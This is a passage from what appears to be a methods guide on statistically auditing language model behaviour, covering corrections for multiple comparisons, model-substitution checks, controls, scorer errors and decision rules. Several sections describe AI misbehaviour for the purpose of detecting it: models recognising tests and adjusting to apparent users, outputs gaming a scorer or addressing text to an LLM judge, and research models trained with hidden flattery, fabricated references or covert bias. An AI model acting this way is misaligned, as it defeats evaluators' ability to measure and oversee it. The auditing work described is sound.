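Testing more conditions increases the chance of a false finding. If a model does not respond to any of ten unrelated cues, ten separate comparisons at the 5% level will produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 36 independent comparisons, the number Vohra and Ravikiran planned in their study of demographic bias, the figure would be 84%.

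The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. If the accountant's approval had been one of ten cues in the invented audit, each comparison would need a 99.5% interval (*z* = 2.81 in the formulas). With the same counts, Newcombe's interval for the difference, corrected for clustering, would widen from 3.4–17.0 points to 0.3–20.3, which barely excludes zero.

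Holm's method controls the same risk but is less strict. It multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less, and so on. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, the method raises it to match. Kwon made four comparisons, so 0.017 becomes 0.017 × 4 = 0.068. The next value, 0.019, becomes 0.019 × 3 = 0.057, which is then raised to 0.068. Neither result would have been significant, even without the correction for clustering.

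Choosing which comparisons to correct together is partly a matter of judgment, and the choice can change the result. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested how language models change a probability estimate when they receive new information. The study applied Holm's method to four hypotheses within each of 15 model configurations. This limits false positives within each configuration, but does not protect a reader who picks the most striking result from all 60 tests. Jhang fixed the groups before the main runs, which at least rules out choosing them to suit the results.

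The record should list every condition tested and every planned comparison, including those that showed no difference, because no correction for multiple comparisons works if the record omits conditions that the auditor tried and dropped. The estimate for the condition with the largest effect also tends to be too high, because a condition is more likely to rank first when chance has inflated its estimate. Retesting that condition on new prompts gives a fairer estimate.

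### Adding the unscored outputs

A reader also needs to know whether a conclusion would hold if chance and the unscored outputs both went against it. Where Jhang could not get a usable answer even after a retry, the study fills the gap with the value least favourable to the conclusion, then reruns the bootstrap on the completed data. It describes the conclusion as holding in the worst case only if the new interval still supports it.

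In the invented audit, the conclusion is that the cue raises the approval rate, so the least favourable values are those that give the lower worst-case bound. With refusals treated as unknown, these are rates of 12.0% with the cue and 9.75% without it. The table uses Newcombe's method, with ρ = 0.5 and four completions per prompt, instead of a bootstrap, which would need the results for each prompt. The upper limits come from filling in the missing values the opposite way.

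| Invented audit: difference between conditions | Worst-case bounds alone | With sampling error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusals unknown | 2.25 to 27.25 points | −4.7 to 35.2 points |
| Refusal counts as absence | 4.25 to 15.25 points | −2.4 to 22.5 points |

The difference stays above zero under sampling error alone or the worst-case bounds alone, but not under both together. The combined range is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes both an unlikely pattern of hidden answers and sampling error in the same direction. Pairing would narrow the range somewhat. A bootstrap could widen it if the refusals fall on a few prompts, because filling the gaps with identical values would create new clusters.

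Using more prompts reduces only the sampling error. If the auditor had used 400 sheets instead of 100 and found the same rates, the range would start at 1.0 point with refusals counted as absence, but would still start at −1.2 points with refusals treated as unknown.

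## Checks that the right system was tested and the test worked

The rates and intervals so far assume that all 800 requests in the invented audit reached the named model with the cue intact, and that the scorer classified the replies correctly. If any of these assumptions is false, the result can be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

### What identifies the tested system

The record should give the exact version identifier that the provider returns with each reply, because a product name can cover several checkpoints, and even checkpoints from the same training procedure can behave very differently. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, repeated the final stage of a small model's training 20 times and measured how often each checkpoint admitted that its solution to an arithmetic puzzle had failed. The rate ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, although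 the checkpoints all solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles. Auditors therefore can't apply a result from one checkpoint to a retrained one, even if the two are equally capable.

The auditor also has to state where the requests went. Many researchers reach closed models through resellers like the relays that Fang and colleagues examined. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. Eleven failed, and three more gave answers unusually far from the official model's. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own interface and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint can support a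 suspicion that a model was substituted but can't prove it, and that an endpoint that passes once may serve a different model later.

The sampling settings include the temperature, the token limit, any penalty for repeating words and the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message). Auditors should note in the record any setting they leave at the provider's default, because the provider can change a default without notice.

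The record should also include whether the provider's safeguards were on, because an audit measures what users encounter when filters are on and comes closer to measuring the checkpoint when they are off. Outside auditors usually can't switch filters off or find out which ones are running, and they should then enter "unknown".

Finally, the system behind an endpoint can change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked the probabilities that endpoints return for output tokens. It detected a change in grok-4 at xAI during monitoring from July to October 2025, and one in gpt-4o at Microsoft's Azure between June and December. Sending the requests for both conditions in random order keeps such a change from being mistaken for an effect of the cue, but each rate would still combine results from two systems.

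To detect a change, the auditor can send the same set of unrelated prompts at the start and end of the audit, then test whether the two sets of replies differ. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a version that uses only the first token of each reply, which keeps the cost low enough for repeated checks.

### Model Equality Testing

Comparing two sets of replies is difficult because even an unchanged model rarely writes the same text twice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a statistical test of whether both sets could have come from the same distribution of completions. The test has four steps.

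1. The auditor collects two samples of completions for the same prompts with the same settings. One comes from the endpoint and the other from a reference, such as published weights that the auditor runs. Gao and colleagues typically used 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt from each source.
2. A program compares pairs of completions for the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character or token. For example, "total 41" and "total 47" match in seven of eight characters.
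3. The program calculates a distance between the samples. It adds the average similarity within the endpoint's sample to the average within the reference sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. If completions match in 60% of positions within each sample but in only 50% between them, the distance is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. For two samples from the same source, it is zero on average.
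4. A permutation test shows whether the distance could be due to chance. The program pools the completions, reassigns them at random to two samples and recalculates the distance, many times over. The *p*-value is the share of reassignments with a distance at least as large as the real one. An auditor who can draw freely from the reference can instead compare many pairs of reference samples.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's *power*, the probability that it detects a real difference, and found a median of 77.4% across various kinds of modified models. The table gives their results, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, for an endpoint advertised as serving Llama 3.1 8B that actually serves something else. *Quantized* models store their weights with less numerical precision to save memory, and *watermarked* models leave a statistical trace in their text.

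| What the endpoint actually serves | Power |
|---|---:|
| OLMo 7B or GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4 bits | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, watermarked | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 8 bits | 7% |

The test detects 8-bit quantization only 7% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. A pass therefore makes a crude model swap unlikely but is weak evidence against small changes.

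In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints at nine providers, all serving one of four Llama models. They used Meta's published weights as the reference at two levels of precision, and counted a difference only if the endpoint deviated from both. They repeated each test ten times and flagged the 11 endpoints for which at least half of the repetitions found a difference. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the samples suggest that Perplexity's endpoint produced less varied text, so the distance does not show that Perplexity had swapped the model. The results are also two years old, so they don't show what the same providers serve today.

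Honest providers also differ in their settings, so a test that uses a single reference setting could flag an honest provider. For example, *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that one model developer's own endpoint discouraged repeated words by default. But when *API-TAIL* calibrated an adapted version of Model Equality Testing to accept a range of legitimate settings, the test lost all its power to detect an endpoint that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model.

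The company's own method scores how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for the overall temperature and counts the replies that remain surprising. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but detected nothing in one setting. It flagged each of 26 ordinary endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. The method needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't check closed models. Nobody independent of the company appears to have tested it yet.

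An auditor can calculate how far an undetected substitution could shift a measured rate. In the invented audit, the measured rate with the cue was 15.0%. Suppose another model had written 10% of the valid outputs behind that figure. If that model approved every faulty sheet, the named model's rate would be (0.15 − 0.10)/0.90 = 5.6%. If it approved none, the named model's rate would be 0.15/0.90 = 16.7%. The named model's rate could therefore be anywhere between these two figures, even before allowing for sampling error.

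### Gateways in 2026

Auditors without access to the weights can compare an endpoint with the developer's official interface. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* for ten gateways, which offer models from several companies through one interface. Their tool, GateScope, sends 55 questions about mathematics, science, geography and recent events, with instructions to list the reasoning steps in a fixed format. A separate classifier for each of 24 models predicts whether that model produced the reply, using features such as correctness and the number and length of the steps. Lin and colleagues trained the classifiers on replies from official endpoints and sent every question to each gateway five times, giving 275 replies per model.

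GateScope attributed 97.1% of GPT-5's replies to GPT-5 on the official endpoint. Among the nine gateways with a result for the model, the share ranged from 13.1% to 97.1%, and four were above 90%. The lowest figure is hard to explain by chance or ordinary classifier errors. But it does not mean that the gateway sent 13.1% of requests to GPT-5, because a gateway that adds instructions could also change the features the classifier uses. Lin and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot and withheld the gateways' names, so an auditor can't use the study to choose a safe gateway.

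GateScope also tests whether a gateway passes on the whole conversation. In a 25-turn exchange, the user states a preference, changes it halfway through and asks for it at the end. GPT-4o passed the check at turn 24 in all five runs through the official endpoint, but in only one run through one of the gateways. That gateway could have substituted a cheaper model or dropped part of the conversation. Either would be a serious problem for an audit with a cue. If a gateway removed the sentence about the accountant, the prompts in both conditions would be identical, and the audit would find no effect even if the sentence would have changed the model's response.

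### A positive control on the same system

A *positive control* is a case in which the auditor knows that the behaviour is present, so a working test must detect it. In the invented audit, the auditor could use the same endpoint and add an instruction to accept any sheet that an accountant has approved. The approval rate with the cue should be close to 100%. If it stays near 5%, the cue may not be reaching the model, the endpoint may be returning stored answers, or the scorer may be misreading the outputs. The model might also have ignored the instruction, which the auditor can check by reading the outputs.

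*The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows why the control has to run on the very system under test. Kim and colleagues checked language models that process text from left to right for a software fault that lets later words affect the processing of earlier ones. They ran each model on two texts that differed only in the last token and compared its internal values at every earlier position. Any difference reveals the fault. This is not a black-box audit, because it needs access to those internal values, but the problem they ran into can affect any test that counts finding nothing as a pass.

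As a positive control, Kim and colleagues inserted 24 artificial leaks into each model, one at a time. The test located all 192 leaks across eight checkpoints. Three checkpoints from the Falcon-H1 family also showed no difference between the two texts, and without this control they would have been recorded as clean. But the test detected none of the 24 leaks inserted into each of them. These models had loaded in a broken state and returned identical outputs whatever the input, so the difference was always zero. The researchers don't know which part of their setup caused this and make no claim about the models themselves.

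They now report a clean verdict only if the positive control passes on the same loaded checkpoint, and call a checkpoint that fails the control "not audited". Some models' software did not allow them to insert leaks, so they call a clean verdict on those models "provisional".

A test that passes its positive control can still miss faults if its conditions are too narrow. The eight checkpoints passed with 48-token texts. Kim and colleagues later found real leaks in two other models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, which process long texts in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens, respectively. The leaks appeared only when a text was longer than one chunk, so a 48-token test could not have found them, even if it caught every inserted fault.

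The control in the invented audit has a similar limit. An explicit instruction has a much stronger effect than a passing remark about an accountant, so the control can show that the test works but not that it would detect a small effect. To find out whether it would, the auditor needs weaker controls or a calculation of the test's power.

### Negative controls and shuffled data

A *negative control* is a case in which the auditor knows that the behaviour or effect is absent. The invented audit could include a third condition with a sentence of the same length that mentions an accountant but no approval. If this sentence also raised the approval rate by 10 points, the auditor could no longer attribute the increase to the accountant's approval. As another negative control, the auditor could send answers from a simple program that adds up each sheet correctly through the same parser and scorer.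 The recorded rate of false approvals should then be zero.

Shuffling the data provides a negative control without new requests to the model. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) uses this control in JANUS, a procedure for finding properties of test questions that are associated with a model's errors. In the paper's main example, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 102 of 160 questions about linked tables correctly. Its error rate was 65% when a question required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% when it didn't. An auditor who examines many properties will find some large gaps by chance, so the size of this gap is not convincing on its own.

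JANUS therefore takes the yes-or-no labels for a property, such as "long chain", and shuffles them across the questions while leaving the errors where they are. A shuffled property, or *decoy*, has no real connection with the errors, so any gap it shows is due to chance. If *R* of *L* real properties and *D* of *K* decoys have gaps above some threshold, the estimated share of false findings among the *R* is

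(*L*/*K*) × *D* / *R*

The main example had 10 properties and 200 decoys. If 6 properties and 4 decoys exceeded a threshold, the estimate would be (10/200) × 4/6 = 3.3%. JANUS picks the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at 10% or less. It then checks the selected properties on questions set aside beforehand, where the gap must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points. Six properties passed in the main example, five of them related to long chains. None passed on samples from two public benchmarks.

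Repantis and colleagues also tested how often JANUS reports false patterns. They kept the labels fixed and shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so any pattern it reported was false by construction. With the setup for the LongBench v2 benchmark, JANUS reported at least one false pattern in 8.5% of the shuffles, compared with 1.4% for the Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard correction for multiple tests. In a separate run, increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 lowered JANUS's rate from 8.4% to 3.7%.

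The procedure also misses most moderate effects. When Repantis and colleagues planted a pattern in simulated data that raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, JANUS confirmed it less than 10% of the time. For the LongBench v2 setup, a pattern had to raise the error rate by 46 to 47 points for JANUS to find it 80% of the time. The null results on the two benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the model's errors have no pattern, as the paper acknowledges.

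In the invented audit, the auditor could repeatedly shuffle the labels "with the cue" and "without the cue" among the eight completions for each sheet, and count how often the difference in approval rates reaches 10 points. Shuffling within each sheet keeps differences in difficulty between sheets from distorting the comparison.

### How scorer errors shift a rate

The scorer in the invented audit reads only the last word, so it would count "this total is not correct" as an approval. Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a scorer makes such errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of outputs with the target behaviour that the scorer flags, and *specificity* is the share of outputs without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged. The auditor can estimate both with a blind human check like the one for the sorting program.

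Overall agreement with human labels is a poor summary of how well a scorer works, just as it was for sorting. If 5% of outputs are approvals, a broken scorer that never detects one still matches the human labels 95% of the time.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how errors of both kinds affect a measured rate:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

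Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose people labelled 140 outputs from the invented audit, and the scorer correctly classified 38 of 40 approvals (a sensitivity of 95%) and 97 of 100 rejections (a specificity of 97%). The corrected rate with the cue is (0.15 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.12/0.92 = 13.0%. Without the cue it is 0.02/0.92 = 2.2%, less than half of the observed 5.0%. False positives make up a larger share of a low observed rate because most of the outputs are rejections, which the scorer can misclassify as approvals.

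| Invented audit, rates over valid outputs | With the cue | Without the cue | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As scored | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0 points |
| Corrected, with specificity of 97% in both conditions | 13.0% | 2.2% | 10.9 points |
| Corrected, with specificity of 90% with the cue and 97% without | 5.9% | 2.2% | 3.7 points |

The correction adds uncertainty because the sensitivity and specificity come from a small sample. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes this uncertainty. With 140 labelled outputs, and ignoring the clustering of completions by prompt, it runs from 7.0% to 18.7% with the cue and from 0% to 6.3% without it. The corresponding Wilson intervals, which don't account for scorer errors, are 11.5% to 19.3% and 3.2% to 7.7%. Because the corrected interval without the cue includes 0%, scorer errors could account for all 19 approvals recorded in that condition.

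The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. A cue may change how the model phrases its answers, and so how often the scorer misreads them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same problem in comparisons between two models. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 1.09 for answers by Gemma 3. A sum of 1 means the judge's verdict carries no information about whether an answer is correct. In one such comparison, applying the same correction to both models produced a confident finding that the better model was worse.

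Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's *J*, the scorer's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, for each model. Correcting the observed rate for scorer errors involves dividing by *J*, so if *J* is 0.2, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. An audit that compares conditions should likewise validate the scorer in each condition and report each *J* with an interval.

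A scorer can also be conservative by design. For another set of checkpoints, Feng and colleagues compared an automatic detector with readers who did not know its results. According to the detector, the checkpoints admitted between 5.6% and 62.8% of their failures. Calibrating against the readers' labels raised that range to between 17.3% and 100%. Both methods show that the checkpoints differ widely, but treating the detector's figures as actual rates would greatly understate how often the checkpoints admitted their failures.

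### Reading the transcripts

A person who reads the complete outputs can find mistakes that nobody thought to test for. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small models to reason before answering multiple-choice questions, but scored only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy fell to 14.2%, from 79.6% under the other prompts, and all five models did worse than random guessing. Reading a few transcripts would have revealed the mismatch. Because Karmakar and Chatterjee had saved the full replies, they could correct the result without new requests. When they searched those replies for a final answer, average accuracy was 75.5%.

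In a useful review, people read a random sample of outputs from every condition and each scorer verdict, plus any outputs that look unusual. The reviewers should not know which condition an output came from, although this can be hard to hide if the model repeats a cue that identifies the condition. The record should include how many outputs they read, what they were looking for and what they found.

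Readers should look for signs that the model recognised a test, such as a remark that the expense sheet seems artificial or that someone has probably planted an error in it. This matters because models can adjust their behaviour to the apparent user, as in the Transluce experiment with supposed employees of AI laboratories. Counting such remarks gives only a lower limit, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Varying the realism of the prompts is more informative. The auditor could add invoice numbers, plausible company names and an ordinary covering message to half of the sheets, then compare the approval rates. A large difference would suggest that the result depends on how artificial the prompts look, though it wouldn't prove that the model had recognised a test.

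Readers should also look for exploits, which are outputs that get a good score without doing the task. In the invented audit, a model could get a false-approval rate of zero by ending every reply with "incorrect" and never checking a number. The auditor can expose this strategy by including sheets without errors, on which "incorrect" is the wrong answer. If another language model scores the outputs, an output might instead contain text addressed to the scorer, such as a claim that someone has already verified the answer. The record should give the rate under each reasonable way of handling such outputs, as with the cheating runs in METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

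### Which failures void a result

Some of these failures make a result impossible to interpret, while others only narrow what it means. The best-practice document of NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, does not cover how to interpret results, so the consequences below are proposals. The first two rows follow Kim and colleagues' practice. To *void* a claim means that the audit no longer counts as evidence for or against it. Voiding a whole audit leads to the label "not auditable".

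| Diagnostic | Proposed consequence |
|---|---|
| The positive control fails on the tested endpoint | Void any finding that the behaviour is absent |
| The auditor can't run a positive control | Qualify a clean result as provisional |
| The negative control shows the same effect as the cue | Void the claim that the cue caused the effect |
| An identity test finds a mismatch with the named model | Void claims about the named model; keep the result for this endpoint on these dates |
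| The endpoint changed during the audit | Void the comparison if the conditions ran at different times; otherwise qualify it |
| The provider's settings or safeguards are unknown | Qualify the result as applying to the endpoint as served |
| The scorer's *J* is close to zero in any condition | Void the rates and rescore the saved outputs |
| The scorer makes errors at a known and moderate rate | Qualify the rates and report them with and without correction |
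| Some outputs suggest that the model recognised a test | Qualify the result, especially a clean one |
| Exploits account for most of the good scores | Void the clean result |

A failed control does not affect every finding equally. If the invented audit's positive control failed, an approval rate of zero would mean nothing, but a 10-point difference between the conditions would still need an explanation. If the negative control failed because any extra sentence raised the approval rate by 10 points, the auditor would have to withdraw the claim about the accountant's approval. The finding that the model approved more faulty sheets when the prompt contained an extra sentence would still hold, and may be worth reporting.

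As with the sorting rules, the auditor should fix these consequences, along with thresholds such as the lowest acceptable *J*, before the main run.

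## Decision labels and the rules behind them

In the invented audit, the model approved faulty sheets an estimated 10 points more often when the prompt mentioned the accountant. Calling the model "flagged" is a decision that depends on both this estimate and a judgment about how large a difference has to be to matter, which the data cannot provide.

The record should therefore give the estimate and the label separately. With the label, it should give the threshold, the interval the auditor compared with it, and the date the auditor fixed the rule. The date matters because an auditor who chooses the threshold after seeing the estimate can get either verdict. For example, an estimate of 10 points is above a threshold of 5 but below one of 12.

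### Four labels

The four labels proposed here depend on whether the test worked and on where the interval lies.

| Label | Did the test pass its checks? | What the interval shows | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Yes | The effect is larger than the threshold | Investigate or act |
| Not flagged | Yes | The effect is smaller than the threshold | None for this behaviour |
| Inconclusive | Yes | The effect could be on either side | Collect more data |
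| Not auditable | No | Nothing, because the test may not have worked | Repair the test or the access |

Each label applies to one behaviour and one checkpoint, as the endpoint served it on the dates of the audit, and "not flagged" does not mean "safe".

Auditors have good reason to keep the last two labels separate, as medical researchers do with similar cases. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, distinguish results that nobody can interpret, such as a blurred scan, from results that lie between clearly positive and clearly negative. An in-between result still gives valid information about the patient. Similarly, an interval of 3.4 to 17.0 points doesn't settle whether the difference exceeds 5, but it does make a difference of 30 points very unlikely, whereas a test whose positive control failed can't rule out a difference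 of any size.

Indeterminate results also have to stay in the record. *STARD 2015*, by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, lists 30 items that reports on the accuracy of medical tests should include. Separate items cover how the researchers handled indeterminate results, how they handled missing data, and what cut-off they used for a positive result, including whether they specified it in advance. Stahlmann and colleagues explain that leaving out patients with indeterminate results can make a test look more accurate than it is, because mostly clear cases remain.

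*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends giving indeterminate results their own row in the table and counting each one as an error, whether or not the patient has the disease. Suppose an auditor tests a method on ten checkpoints known to have some behaviour, and the method flags six, clears one and is inconclusive on three. The detection rate is 6/7, or 86%, if the inconclusive results are left out, and 6/10, or 60%, if they are counted as errors.

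A checklist doesn't guarantee that anyone reports indeterminate results. According to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, fewer than 20% of 114 studies in the journal *European Radiology* stated how they handled them.

### One rule applied to the invented audit

Suppose the auditor in the invented audit fixed this rule before sending any requests. The checkpoint is flagged if the whole 95% interval for the difference in approval rates lies above 5 points, and not flagged if the whole interval lies below 5 points. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

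| How the auditor calculates the interval (invented audit) | 95% interval | Label |
|---|---:|---|
| Valid outputs, treated as independent | 5.6 to 14.7 points | Flagged |
| Valid outputs, corrected for clustering by prompt | 3.4 to 17.0 points | Inconclusive |
| The same, also paired by prompt with an assumed correlation of 0.5 | 5.1 to 14.9 points | Flagged |
| Requested completions, corrected for clustering | 1.1 to 13.6 points | Inconclusive |

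The first flag is not defensible, because four completions for the same sheet are not independent. The third row would be the best choice if the auditor had calculated the correlation from the results for each prompt, but the correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. The label should therefore be "inconclusive" based on the published counts.

The table also shows that "the 95% interval" is too vague for a decision rule. Unless the rule specifies the formula and the denominator, an auditor can pick the calculation that gives the label they prefer.

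The corrected interval lies entirely above zero, which is good evidence that the cue raises the approval rate. "Inconclusive" means only that the audit did not establish whether the increase is more than 5 points.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show absence

Many reports use a simpler rule and conclude that there is no difference if the difference they measure isn't statistically significant. Suppose the auditor had collected only 20 independent outputs per condition and found three approvals with the cue and one without. The rates would again be 15% and 5%, but the *p*-value would be about 0.6 and the interval would run from −11 to 31 points. "No significant difference" would be correct, but the result would also be compatible with the cue adding 30 points. This rule also makes a finding of no difference easier to get with a small audit, which is less likely to detect one.

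*Equivalence testing* starts by assuming that the difference is large enough to matter. The auditor declares a margin *m* in advance, the largest difference that would still be unimportant, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out anything larger. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one for whether the difference is above −*m* and the other for whether it is below +*m*. Both succeed if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% risk of error at its own end.

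The "not flagged" rule in the invented audit uses only the upper limit, because a cue that makes the model more careful is not the concern. It is also stricter than the equivalence test, because its 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, while a 90% interval leaves 5%. Suppose the auditor had measured a rate of 5.0% in both conditions, with 380 valid outputs in each. Corrected for clustering, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −5.2 to 5.2 points, so the label would be "inconclusive". The 90% interval would run from −4.3 to 4.3 points and would show equivalence within 5 points. An auditor who did this calculation at the planning stage would see that 100 prompts are barely enough to clear a model under either rule.

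Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of test questions needed to show that two models are equally accurate. Singh uses it for compressed models, such as quantized ones. If the models really are equally accurate, a test has an 80% chance of showing equivalence with

*n* = ( (1.645 + 0.842) / *m* )² × *d*

questions, where *d* is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 maths problems, averaged over five runs. But one version was right and the other wrong on 17.66% of the problems, and the two directions nearly cancelled out. Showing equivalence within 2 points would have taken 2,730 problems. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

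Singh also analysed 1,398 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from an old public leaderboard. The difference was not statistically significant in 1,027 of them. Only 60 of these showed equivalence within 2 points, and the other 967 had too little data to show either a difference or equivalence. In eight further comparisons, the difference was statistically significant but was shown to be smaller than 2 points, so readers cannot tell from a significance label alone whether a difference is large enough to matter.

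### Seventeen claims without a margin

Developers often say that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Singh collected 17 such claims: seven from papers on compression methods, seven from official model cards or blogs, and three from software vendors' documentation. One was excluded because the quotation Singh had recorded did not appear in the source.

None of the remaining 16 sources set a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave a number, but it was always a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model retained. A measured result can't serve as its own margin, because every result would then pass.

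Five of the 16 claims could not be assessed numerically. For four of them, the source left out necessary information, such as the sample size or the original model's score, or showed its main evidence only as a chart. The fifth concerned image captions, which receive graded scores, so a method based on right and wrong answers did not apply.

Singh judged the other 11 against a margin of 2 points. Ten of the evaluations had enough questions. The eleventh, in the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, had 1,838 questions and needed about 2,010, but this shortfall depends on Singh's estimate of how often the two models disagree. The sources' main problem was failing to define "equivalent", not small samples. None of them released the answers to individual questions for the tasks behind its claim, so outsiders could not run the missing test.

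Singh does not call any of the claims false or treat 16 sources as representative of the field. Singh worked without a second human reviewer, using two separate language-model sessions to extract the data and then resolving the differences between their results.

### Guard bands in metrology

Metrology, the science of measurement, has long dealt with results that fall close to a limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces JCGM 106, an international guide to deciding whether an item meets a specification. In the guide, a decision rule is a documented rule for how measurement uncertainty affects acceptance or rejection, and laboratories typically set and state it before they compare a result with the requirement.

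The simplest rule is to accept every item whose measured value is within the permitted limits. If the measured value is at a limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%. In the invented audit, this rule would flag the model because 10 is more than 5, whatever the interval.

A *guard band* is a margin between the permitted limit and a second limit that the laboratory applies to its measurements. Under guarded acceptance, an item is accepted only if its measured value is inside the permitted range by at least the width of the band. If the band is two standard uncertainties wide (the standard uncertainty is metrology's counterpart of the standard error) and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, an accepted item has at most a 2.3% probability of actually being outside the range.

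Guarded rejection is the opposite rule and suits accusations. In the guide's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only at a measured speed of about 107 km/h or more.

The rule in the invented audit has a guard band on each side of the 5-point threshold. With the correction for clustering and a 5% approval rate without the cue, a flag requires a measured difference of at least about 12 points, and "not flagged" requires one slightly below zero or lower. Anything in between is inconclusive. The guide's 2.3% risk is the probability that a particular accepted item is bad. The audit's risk is slightly different. If the true difference were exactly 5 points, about 2.5% of repeated audits would wrongly produce a flag.

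JCGM 106 covers only acceptance and rejection, so a borderline item is rejected under guarded acceptance and accepted under guarded rejection. Which rule is better depends on who should bear the risk of a wrong decision. A company deciding whether to release a model might treat a borderline result as a failure, while a journalist about to accuse a provider of swapping models should not publish based on one. Both can use the same audit if it has a separate "inconclusive" label.

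### A preregistered screen

*Preregistering* a rule means recording it in a dated document before seeing the results. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a preregistered rule to select models for an experiment. They started with 13 models from AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours. Their method retrains a small share of the weights, so it isn't a black-box audit, but the selection relied only on prompts and outputs.

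To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour more than 50% of the time on prompts designed to trigger it. The lower limit of the 95% interval for the difference between its rate and that of the unmodified model, Qwen3-14B, also had to exceed 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 models passed, including one that invents references when asked for sources on AI safety. The six that failed included one trained to flatter users and one trained to subtly favour Russian interests in policy analysis.

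The high thresholds made sense because Kane and colleagues wanted clear cases on which to test their method, but the screen's results would be misleading as verdicts on the models. A model that flatters users 45% of the time would fail the screen, as would one that never does. The screen also has only two outcomes, so it doesn't separate models clearly below a threshold from those with too little data.

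The two criteria also treat uncertainty differently. The first compares the measured rate directly with 50%, so a model with a true rate of 45% could pass if its measured rate was 51%. The second has a guard band because it uses the lower limit of the interval.

### Objections to labels

Statisticians often object that labels discard information. An interval that starts at 5.1 points and one that starts at 4.9 provide almost the same evidence, yet the rule gives them different labels. Bossuyt and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in medicine, where dividing a continuous test result into positive and negative is not always appropriate. If nobody has to act on an audit, the estimate and interval may be enough. But someone usually has to decide whether to deploy, buy or investigate a model. Without a stated rule, that person will apply an unstated one, which may well be statistical significance.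 Publishing the interval next to the label preserves the information the label leaves out.

Nobody can derive a threshold of 5 points from the data. OIML describes the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences. An auditor can still give a reason for the threshold. For example, if a company submits 1,000 faulty sheets with such a cue every month, a 5-point difference means 50 additional false approvals a month. Readers who prefer a different threshold can apply it to the published interval.

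| Threshold (invented audit) | Uncorrected interval, 5.6 to 14.7 | Corrected interval, 3.4 to 17.0 |
|---:|---|---|
| 3 points | Flagged | Flagged |
| 5 points | Flagged | Inconclusive |
| 10 points | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 15 points | Not flagged | Inconclusive |
| 20 points | Not flagged | Not flagged |

The more serious worry is that a developer could avoid a flag by commissioning an audit so small that its result is likely to be "inconclusive", and that an auditor who wants to avoid a dispute could go along with it. To prevent this, the plan should state how likely the audit is to reach a definite verdict. If the true rates in the invented audit are 15% and 5%, 100 prompts give only about a 30% chance of a flag, using the interval corrected for clustering but not for pairing. An 80% chance would take roughly 360 prompts.

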